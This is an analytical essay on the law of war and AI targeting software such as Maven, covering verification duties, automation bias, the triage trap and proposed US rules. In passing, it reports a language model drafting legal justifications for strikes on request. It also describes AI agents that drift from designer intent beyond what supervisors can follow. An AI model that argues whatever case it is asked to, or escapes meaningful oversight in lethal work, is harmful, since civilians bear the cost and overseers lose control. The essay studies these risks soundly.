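The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but many of its targeting rules bind them as customary law, meaning rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify targets is probably customary law.

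| Duty | Articles | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 57(2)(a)(i) | Everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective |
| Presume civilian status | 50(1), 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and a house or school as not in military use |
| Judge proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated |
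| Cancel or suspend | 57(2)(b) | Stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive |

Suppose software reports that a militia stores weapons in a house. The staff must look for evidence to confirm or refute this, and if they are still in doubt, they must treat the house as a civilian home. If they conclude that it is a weapons store, they must weigh the military value of destroying it against the danger to the neighbours. If the crew sees children in the yard on the way in, it may have to call off the attack.

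The treaty does not specify how much doubt requires an attacker to presume that a person or object is protected. Lawyers often describe the threshold as enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to state that customary law contained no such presumption. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

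Software that scores people makes the problem more visible. *The 'Need' for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) points out that an army using a system that is right 90 percent of the time knows in advance that one in ten of its targets will be wrong. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that accepting this error rate makes unlawful attacks virtually certain. Wolf is more permissive, reasoning that every method of telling fighters from civilians makes errors and that the relevant rate is the one left after people have reviewed the software's proposals. On this view, an extremely high rate could make the whole method indiscriminate, and below that level the attacker must still take any feasible measure that would reduce it.

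Wolf's position seems closer to the existing law, since soldiers also make mistakes when they identify people by sight. But an attacker can rely on it only if someone has measured the error rate, and Wolf considers measuring it the first precaution to take.

### One set of rules for both kinds of strike

Additional Protocol I does not mention deliberate or dynamic targeting. Its duties apply to "attacks", whether staff have prepared them for a month or ten minutes. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, likewise describes planned and dynamic targeting as two ways of working under the same law.

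Attackers must take "feasible" precautions, which states generally take to mean those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. On Wolf's reading, an attacker weighs the civilians a precaution would spare against its military disadvantages, such as delay, the need for extra staff, more danger to troops or the escape of real targets. Most rules of war do not allow this comparison. For example, an army may not deliberately bomb a civilian building even if sparing it would be a military disadvantage.

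Wolf gives the example of a measure that would halve a system's errors but take more computing time. For a system that gets two in ten proposals wrong, the measure would prevent 100 errors in every 1,000 proposals. For a system that gets one in 100 wrong, it would prevent only five. The delay could therefore be obligatory for the first system but optional for the second.

The same brief review can be lawful for one target and unlawful for another. Three minutes may be all that is feasible for a missile launcher that is about to move, but would be hard to defend for a warehouse that will still be there next week, because the staff could easily have taken longer. A staff that puts a barely examined target into a scheduled plan is therefore in a weaker legal position than one that examines a fleeting target just as briefly.

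### Urgency of the attacker's own making

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. On this view, a commander who adopts a faster method remains responsible for the checks it leaves no time to make. This is an interpretation of "feasible", since the treaty does not say it expressly. Wolf's list of military disadvantages suggests a reply, because it includes slowing down an operation, which a commander may take into account.

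Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced shortages of time. Their example of an inherent shortage is a nuclear missile warning, where less than 30 minutes may pass between launch and impact. Their example of an induced shortage is the pressure for more targets in Gaza that Israeli intelligence staff described.

Inherent urgency deserves weight because delay can kill. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher, and ten more minutes of watching would cut the chance of a wrong strike from 10 to 2 percent. If a wrong strike would kill four civilians, waiting saves 0.32 lives on average. But if a real launcher has a one-in-five chance of firing during those ten minutes and its missile would kill ten people, waiting loses 1.8 lives on average. If the target is a warehouse that threatens nobody that day, waiting brings the same benefit with almost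 no downside. The law doesn't prescribe this rough calculation, and the attacker must still resolve any real doubt in favour of civilians.

Time pressure is often partly unavoidable and partly chosen. Suppose a commander plans 1,000 strikes for the first day of a war, and the staff can properly review only 700 of the targets before the attack. On the morning of the attack, it is too late to review the rest. But the duty to verify also binds "those who plan" an attack, and during planning it was feasible to add reviewers or postpone 300 strikes. The planners therefore need a reason for the pace when they choose it. The need to hit missile launchers before they scatter is a good reason to strike the launchers quickly, but it does not justify the same pace for a records office on the same list.

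The side that started a war can still face time pressure that is not self-imposed. The rules on how to fight apply equally to both sides, so even an aggressor may act quickly against a launcher that is about to fire.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, are more worried that the standard for what counts as reasonable could gradually change. They cite reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Twenty reviewers splitting those targets could spend 72 seconds on each. If most armed forces worked at that pace, a commander who allowed 72 seconds might begin to look reasonable, and courts might accept more civilian deaths as honest mistakes.

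Software could also raise the standard. If a program can compare old and new satellite images of a site in seconds, a commander can hardly claim that comparing them was not feasible. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, notes a related argument that decision-support systems may help armed forces obey the law by analysing more information in less time.

### What the commander could have known

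In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops burn down much of Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he believed that Soviet forces were about to pursue them. He was wrong, but in 1948 an American military tribunal acquitted him on that charge. The judges held that he could honestly have considered the destruction necessary given the information he had at the time.

Lawyers still judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, not by what investigators found later. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, argues that an attacker's obligations depend on the information and resources available at the time, and that civilian harm alone does not prove a failure to take precautions. This standard protects an officer who approves a well-documented target in 30 seconds and turns out to be wrong.

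Commanders can't rely on ignorance they could have prevented. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal. The committee said a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information on potential targets. If a known problem doesn't reach the commander, the fault may lie in how the commander organised the system, even if the final decision looked reasonable.

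Woodcock and Dorsey apply this to the Minab school strike. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that the rules called for revalidating developed targets every three to five years, and that superiors tolerated missed reviews despite repeated warnings from staff. If this is true, the people responsible for the database had reason to expect mistakes of this kind. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that relying on information known to be out of date could amount to reckless disregard for civilians.

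If one office ignored what another knew, the state may have breached its duty to verify the target even though the officer who approved the strike committed no crime. Criminal liability depends on what the officer knew and intended, which is harder to reconstruct when the work passed quickly through many linked programs.

### Checking before the moment of approval

Defenders of rapid approval can argue that people exercise much of their judgement before the final click. Wolf divides the use of a targeting system into stages at which people can prevent mistakes. They first decide what kind of person or object is a lawful target, how to recognise it, which features the software should look for and how high a score it must reach. Later they confirm each proposal, then identify and locate the target. The duty to verify covers every stage, so people can do much of the verification unhurriedly,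 before the software proposes a target.

People can decide a lot in advance by choosing the threshold for marking someone as a target. In one of Wolf's invented examples, 99 percent of the people marked under a strict threshold are real targets, but half of the real targets are missed. A looser threshold finds more fighters but also marks more civilians. A commander who weighs this trade-off carefully may protect more people than a tired reviewer who has an extra minute for each name.

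Early decisions concern types of target, so they can't establish whether a particular house has changed hands. Other facts, such as who is at home on the night of the strike, do not exist until shortly beforehand. Someone must therefore be paying attention just before the strike to fulfil the duties to judge proportionality and to cancel an attack.

The information that person uses also matters. Wolf distinguishes a plausibility test, in which a reviewer judges from the software's own data whether the proposal seems right, from a check that uses information the software did not have. Such a check can reveal errors that are not apparent from the software's data, but only if the new information is relevant. For example, reviewers reportedly checked that a person marked by Lavender was male, which did use new information but could not reveal that a man was a civilian.

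### When a reviewer no longer decides

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the common view that these systems merely assist people. They examine reports of Israel's use of such systems in Gaza and argue that software has taken on core tasks such as identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which may constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. In their earlier article, they warned of action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. People have more opportunities to act on this bias when they have a long list of ready targets.

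Dorsey's *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) extends the concern to proportionality. There is no formula for how many civilian deaths the destruction of a command post would justify. If a program supplies a casualty estimate and a score for the target's value, officers may treat the comparison as a calculation and neglect whatever the numbers leave out, such as the loss of a neighbourhood's only pharmacy. Vestner describes a similar development more neutrally. Programmers need precise parameters, so vague legal terms will probably become more exact as forces build them into software. Exact terms would make decisions more consistent and easier to audit, but a badly chosen number would cause the same mistake in every strike.

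The evidence for these arguments is uneven. Much of it comes from anonymous testimony about one war. Armed forces were already using casualty formulas and working under pressure before AI, and Bo and Dorsey themselves say that very fast decisions raise legal concerns with or without software.

Amoroso and colleagues propose a test for whether a person is really deciding. Diplomats and lawyers have long debated "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Amoroso and colleagues would extend this concept to systems that only give advice. A decision-maker should be able to judge whether the software's conclusions are true, form a considered view of its recommendation, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and reject it. They see the person chiefly as a safeguard against the software's failures. A reviewer who lacks the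 time or information to find an error cannot be that safeguard, even if the rules clearly give them the final word.

Read strictly, this standard might rule out some lawful uses of systems that nobody can fully explain, including ones that make fewer mistakes than people. The standard is more practical if reviewers only need to be able to check the conclusion, for example by looking at the building, without retracing the program's reasoning.

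### Do people notice wrong advice?

People often defer to a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Amoroso and colleagues suggest several reasons why targeting staff might be prone to it. Information on the screen is easier to use than information they have to look for. A first suggestion also pulls later judgements towards it. An officer who overrides the software will take the blame if that goes wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the software.

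In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those without an aid. When it recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. The average effect can be much smaller. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled several medical studies in 2012 and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

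Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because far more people have used AI since then, and its participants were members of the public with no real military task to perform.

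A 2024 experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, more closely resembled a hurried strike. Across two trials, 558 participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

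Deferring to the robot looked especially foolish because its advice was random. If it had been right 90 percent of the time, participants who always obeyed it would have done better than the 70 percent they achieved on their own. Relying on good software can save lives, but people may not be able to tell when it is wrong. If software proposed 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers accepted two-thirds of the wrong ones, they would have approved about 67 mistaken targets.

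Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73 percent and the other 85 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had the same time limit, so the trial does not show how much time pressure contributed.

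No published experiment seems to have tested how well trained targeting staff tell right nominations from wrong ones when the time allowed for each varies. Until someone runs such an experiment, a command cannot know how many errors its reviewers would catch in two minutes, or whether they would catch many more in ten.

### The triage trap

A reviewer can be properly sceptical and still choose badly because the software has removed the other choices. *The Triage Trap*, by Talbert (2026), a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this problem from automation bias, where people see several options and give too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software shows one "best" target, and the commander can only approve or reject it.

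American Patriot missile crews showed automation bias in 2003, according to Talbert, when they trusted automated threat classifications over contrary human observations. This contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. The crews had access to the contrary evidence, so more scepticism might have helped. Scepticism would not have helped in a training exercise that Talbert describes, in which software searched a hotel's camera feeds for a role-player. The man left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the software ranked that feed lower. An analyst recognised his uneven walk only after another sensor suggested he had left and the analyst rewound the footage.

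Suppose a militia headquarters is in one of six houses, and the software gives them probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15, 5 and 5 percent. If the screen highlights only the first house as the best match, it hides a 70 percent chance that this is the wrong house. Showing all six probabilities would make clear to the reviewer that nobody knows which house it is. The law requires the attacker to resolve doubt in favour of civilians, but a reviewer who sees only the highlighted house does not know how much doubt there is.

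The trap can also affect a separate duty under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I. An attacker who can choose between several targets for a similar military advantage must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. A commander who wants to cut a supply route may be shown only the software's top-ranked target, a bridge in a town centre, and not the equally useful bridge in open country ranked just below it. Spending longer on the target folder for the bridge in town would not reveal the alternative.

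Human staffs have always filtered options for commanders, so the risk that filtering hides alternatives isn't unique to AI. Talbert puts more blame on institutions that reward speed than on software, and accepts that missile defence may leave no time to consider alternatives. However, a commander can ask a human staff what it left out, but can see what software rejected only if its designers made it keep and display those options.

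### Agents and judgement at earlier stages

AI agents could remove still more decisions from the person who approves a strike. In these programs, a language model plans a task, uses other tools to carry it out and adjusts the plan as results come in. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a commander telling an agent to find out which of several trucks carries a hostage. The agent searches all the camera feeds and finds a patch of blue in three of them that matches the hostage's clothing. It can send another drone to look, choose which sensors to rely on and decide when it has enough evidence to report back.

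The agent interprets the order and chooses the evidence before a person sees its answer. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor given a case by a police officer who left out the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the innocent suspect ends up in court mainly because of the officer's omission. Similarly, a person's signature on a strike may explain little about why that target was chosen.

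Davidovic argues that the judgement people exercise when they design and test the agent may not explain what it later does, because an agent that sets its own sub-goals and learns from earlier missions can move too far from what its designers intended. Davidovic also doubts that anyone supervising the agent as it works could follow so many steps without using another AI. The supervisor would then be judging that AI's reports and not the target.

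The argument is strongest for agents that control the whole search. Human judgement plays a much larger role when an agent only gathers documents and an analyst can open every source and ask for more. Davidovic also concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have used such agents to combine battlefield data, although the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for developing agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

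In earlier forms of targeting, commanders also relied on analysts they never met to select the evidence, but those analysts had legal duties and an investigator could question them. If an agent takes over their work, the duties remain with the people who decided what it may search, how much confidence it needs and when it must ask for help, and do not pass to the agent. Those people can make their decisions without time pressure, so they would find it hard to claim that proper care was not feasible.

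## Can software restore the checks that speed puts under pressure?

Software could restore several of these checks, especially those that involve finding information a force or the public already has. It is much less useful for discovering what nobody has recorded. Palantir now promotes its technology as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), but no good public evidence shows that targeting software has reduced civilian deaths.

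### The case for automated checks

In several mistaken strikes before AI, such as those in Kapisa, Kunduz and Belgrade, someone on the attacker's side apparently knew the decisive fact. The people approving these strikes needed a way to find it in time. Within seconds, a program can search every record a force holds, whether the target is a vehicle that a drone spotted an hour ago or a bunker known for years.

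Software also makes it practical to study an area before any target appears there. A command could map a whole region's clinics, schools, markets and waterworks in advance, so that if a launcher turns up in a side street, staff can already see what is around it. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has built a version of this. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes a "civilian environment layer" for the shared map in Maven, which targeting, intelligence and planning staffs can all use. A defence official quoted in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) called it a "better layer of protection" for civilians. With a good map, staff facing an unanticipated target would already have some of the background that planners otherwise spend days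 assembling.

Units might also have less reason to avoid checks if they could get a serious review within an hour. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that approval for a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. He blamed rules that demanded complete certainty of no civilian harm. The task force that attacked the Tabqa dam avoided such reviews by calling its strikes self-defence.

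### Six functions

Developers and commanders have proposed or built at least six kinds of automated check.

| Function | Data it needs | Error it could catch | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing old and new images | Clear images of the site from different years | A change of use that is visible from above | The change is indoors, or the program flags every new shed |
| Searching public records | Maps, websites, business listings, social media | A civilian use missing from military databases | The place has no listing, or a false one |
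| Flagging old intelligence | A reliable date for each piece of information | An entry that nobody has rechecked | A recent edit makes an old claim look new |
| Matching against no-strike lists | Current lists and accurate coordinates | A strike on or near a listed place | The place is not on the list |
| Recognising protected objects | Live video, and labelled images for training | Civilians, medical symbols or surrendering soldiers | They are hidden, unmarked or unfamiliar |
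| Drafting legal material | The target folder, the law, the rules of engagement | Missing evidence or an unanswered legal question | The draft argues well from false facts |

The first two functions would have had plenty of evidence to detect in Minab, where the school had a website and, according to Just Security, Iran had taken down the watchtowers by 2016. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have since suggested automatically comparing targets with services like Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. But an army can turn a barracks into a clinic without changing the outside, and small clinics in poor districts often have no website. An enemy who knew about the check could also register a headquarters as a school. Nobody seems to have published a trial showing how many changed sites either method finds.

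Flagging old intelligence is probably the easiest of the six to implement. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that targeting platforms can already flag the age of their data and prompt staff to verify it. But in the best-known field case, commanders reportedly approved the first day's strikes on Iran despite such alerts.

Palantir has demonstrated a tool called the Collateral Concern Check, which searches a circle around a proposed target for places on the no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, a command can add other data, such as mobile phone locations or videos from aid organisations. The user chooses the radius, the extra data and the number of checks, so the protection depends on the settings. A 50-metre radius will miss a school 60 metres away, and a house without phone signals may still have a family in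 it. Palantir does not appear to have published how many protected places the tool finds or misses.

The most detailed public account of software that identifies protected objects concerns Athena AI, an Australian system. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, injuries and signs of surrender, and alerts an operator that a person or object is off limits. Lawyers and philosophers helped write a 70-page framework for it, which the developers review every six months. The article describes testing plans but gives no accuracy results.

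If a program recognises a red cross on a roof, the crew has a reason to stop, but they don't have a reason to fire just because it finds nothing protected. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but the attack was based on a mistake about who was in it.

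There is less public evidence about legal drafting than about the other functions. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Claude model in Maven drafted automated legal justifications for strikes. A program could usefully flag a folder that lacks a civilian-harm estimate or whose only source is five years old. But if staff ask it to justify a strike, it will probably produce a justification, and for Minab that could have been a sound legal argument for attacking a naval base. Asking it for the strongest argument against each strike would come closer to the challenge that the Air Force's inspector general recommended after the 2021 Kabul strike.

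### A 97 percent saving in time

The only precise test result for any of these safeguards comes from Scarlet Dragon, an Army exercise where the civilian protection centre tried an AI assistant it had developed inside Maven. The Department of War reports that civil affairs staff cut the time they needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent.

Cutting checks from 100 minutes to three could let a staff fit them into an urgent strike decision. But Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, object that nobody has independently verified that reduction and that saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. To measure accuracy, testers would have to plant errors in the data, such as a clinic recorded as a barracks, and count how many the staff caught with and without the assistant. Shoker and Dorsey also argue that testers need to examine the software together with its users,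 its data and the pace of operations, because a model that does well on a fixed test may do worse when people have only seconds to judge its output.

The exercise may also have been too easy. In the same annual report, the centre complains that military exercises everywhere lack a realistic civilian environment. If Scarlet Dragon lacked one too, the assistant's quick validation took place in a simpler setting than crews face when they drop bombs.

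### Methods that cannot give reasons

A reviewer can check a program's warning more easily if the program can show what prompted it. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army chief warrant officer who worked on targeting for the 82nd Airborne Division, makes this point in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, drawing on a *Naval Engineers Journal* study of which AI methods suit targeting.

The study rejected random forests and generative adversarial networks as black boxes. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, while a generative adversarial network uses one network to create artificial examples and a second to distinguish them from real ones. Neither method could provide a justification for its targeting solutions, which Crifasi calls a "legal showstopper" because commanders must answer for the necessity and proportionality of a strike. He adds that advanced neural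 networks need large sets of labelled data, which units in the field often lack.

The study rejected a third method, naive Bayes, because it treats each clue as independent even when the clues overlap. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be hostile or friendly. Its speed favours "hostile" by 4 to 1, and so does its altitude. Naive Bayes multiplies the two and gets odds of 16 to 1, or a 94 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile. But if aircraft at that speed always fly at that altitude, the second clue adds nothing, and the right answer is 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

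Crifasi's article is one officer's reading of one study, and he doesn't reject opaque methods everywhere, since he expects deep learning to help detect targets. The distinction makes some sense, because an analyst can check the picture to see whether the software has found a tank but can't tell by looking at a man whether he deserves a high score. Strictly requiring explanations could also lead to more mistakes if the explainable method is less accurate.

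### Two checks of the same record

Staffs can make the same mistake as naive Bayes if they count their checks as independent when they aren't. Imagine a list with 100 wrong targets, 20 because someone mistyped the coordinates and 80 because the military database is wrong about what the site is. A program that compares each target with the database can catch only the 20 typing errors, and adding a second program that reads the same database won't help catch the other 80, however advanced it is. The staff could then report that every target had passed two automated checks, even though 80 were still wrong.

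A check against a different source, such as this month's images or a public map, could catch some of the 80. But a source that seems independent, such as a language model's summary or a recently dated folder, may only repeat the old entry. The Asser Institute says users choose which data a platform searches. That choice would also determine how independent the platform's checks are.

The changes to Maven after the school strike seem intended to address this problem. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026, describes dozens of them. Besides rechecking intelligence, the software now helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, and Central Command has added more public information to the process. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative database. If an analyst sees a warning and drops a school from tomorrow's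 list, the database will still list the school as a naval base until someone changes the entry, and the next staff to use it may not have the same warning.

### Warnings that someone must answer

An automated warning prevents a strike only if a person has the time, the authority and a reason to act on it. False alarms weaken that reason. Suppose 10 sites on a list of 1,000 have become schools or clinics. A program that compares images flags nine of them, but it also flags a fifth of the other 990, because most sites change in some way over the years. The staff receives 207 warnings, and only about one in 23 concerns a school or clinic.

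With a planned list, checking the warnings is still worthwhile. Twenty reviewers who spent half an hour on each warning would finish in just over five hours and find nine of the ten mistakes. In an urgent strike, the commander sees a single warning that is probably false and a launcher that may be about to fire, and will be tempted to go ahead with the strike. The same program could therefore make planned strikes much safer but hardly affect dynamic ones, unless it also showed enough evidence to settle whether the warning was correct in a minute or two.

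The Pentagon was cutting the staff most likely to answer such warnings while it developed the tools. The civilian protection centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The civilian map will also go out of date, as the target database did, unless someone maintains it. NATO has had trouble with this even without such cuts. *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability*, published in June 2026 by NATO's centre for civil-military cooperation (CCOE), reported that Maven was widely described as underused and poorly understood, and that no analytical system is reliable without validated data.

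The department also stopped work on a shared database of civilian harm, which would help show which warnings had been right and which mistakes the software had missed. The Intercept reports that in May 2026, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions against Iran, Admiral Cooper of Central Command knew of only one active civilian casualty investigation. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from public sources, had recorded hundreds of incidents.

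### Thousands of targets a day

Deptula welcomes such tools for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan, where at first the four-star general who ran Central Command had to approve every bomb. He doesn't expect to use them in a war with China, where he thinks there could be thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. Staffs could not examine each one as they had examined a single house in Syria. He also thinks they would rarely need to, because the targets would be things like an invasion fleet at sea or a general in a deeply buried command post, with few civilians nearby.

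An unnamed defence official told the same magazine that the prospect was "terrifying", because relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk. Chinese jamming could also send weapons off course into civilian areas. The official thought anything that made the disaster even slightly smaller was worth considering. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help, for example by predicting how a weapon would damage power or water supplies. But she sees a tension between AI's speed and the need to study who lives near a target.

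Deptula's argument is persuasive against procedures that require a senior general to approve every bomb, but weaker against automated checks, which are among the few that could keep up. If a search took one second per target, a single computer could check a day's 10,000 targets in under three hours. But if a fifth of them produced warnings that each took half an hour to resolve, resolving them would require 1,000 hours of work a day, or about 42 reviewers on duty around the clock. A large military could provide that many if it decided to. The assumption that targets in a major war will be far from civilians is also optimistic, since the first day's targets in Iran included the school in Minab.

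Specialists in civilian protection have begun to adapt their methods. The civilian protection centre and the US command for the Indo-Pacific ran a wargame on large-scale combat. The centre also commissioned a study that suggested assessing civilian harm across a whole campaign when there are too many incidents to investigate separately. Jamming could still disable many automated checks, because a crew that loses its data link also loses access to the lists. The crew over Kunduz lost access this way after an ordinary communications failure.

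### Somalia before and after Maven

The only public comparison of civilian harm before and after the arrival of targeting AI comes from Somalia. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle air base in December 2017. The developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so it should have suited the country better than most, but it was primitive by today's standards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Katrina Manson's book on the project puts the first models' accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, though that figure is not specific to Somalia.

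Bot Mutiny also gives the results of Shabibi's comparison, which uses Airwars' records. The deaths per strike follow from its totals.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

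The larger problem is that the rules changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before then, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Looser rules would probably have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike even without AI.

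The looser rules applied throughout the two years after Maven arrived, but only to about the last nine months of the two years before. The comparison is therefore largely between strict and loose rules. Maven may have added to the harm by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes. It may also have prevented some of the deaths that the looser rules would have caused. The totals are consistent with either explanation, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. His claim that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm is better supported.

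The counts are also uncertain. By February 2020 the US military had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars had counted between 71 and 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Airwars' figures depend on which strikes it includes. Its counts for the two periods around Maven's arrival total at least 104 deaths in four years, yet its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for almost 19 years. The lower figure covers only strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out, so the newer, four-year comparison may include more doubtful ones.

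A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, from the same months and under the same rules. Only the military could run this test, because the list of strikes that used the software is classified. Commanders may have used Maven for the harder cases, so analysts would also have to compare similar targets in similar places.

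## Which rules would protect the checks?

The most useful new rule would probably require a record of how software and staff nominated each target, and who checked it against which evidence. A command could hardly enforce any other limit without such a record. American policy contains few rules of this kind. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons that attack by themselves, but mostly doesn't cover software that only proposes targets. In 2026, members of both houses of Congress tried to close that gap.

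### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out most nomination

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A bill text published by govinfo uses almost the same definition. A drone that circles over a valley and dives on any radar it detects meets the definition. Maven can detect the same radar and recommend a missile to destroy it, but it isn't an autonomous weapon as long as a person approves the strike.

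When software points out targets to an operator or ranks them, the directive treats this as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. It exempts such weapons from senior review. Human approval therefore keeps a system out of the strictest rules, even if the person spent only 20 seconds on the decision.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before its use, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual law that sets American defence policy. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. The weapon's design must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for that judgment.

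The definition leaves out language models, which are not weapons even when they help prepare strikes on a large scale. In a sworn declaration of June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), that work helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. United Nations talks in Geneva have the same limit because their subject is lethal autonomous weapons.

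An existing law, the defence act for fiscal 2026, may also cover Maven. It requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, and it counts any operational system with at least 500 users a year as major. Maven has more than 100,000. But Congress set no performance thresholds, as Basumallik and colleagues note, so the Pentagon will decide how well its own software must perform.

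### What Congress proposed in 2026

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The draft text in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to extend its policies to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The draft names target development and engagement recommendation, so it would clearly cover Maven.

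In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." He said that human planners with different expertise check one another as they work, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

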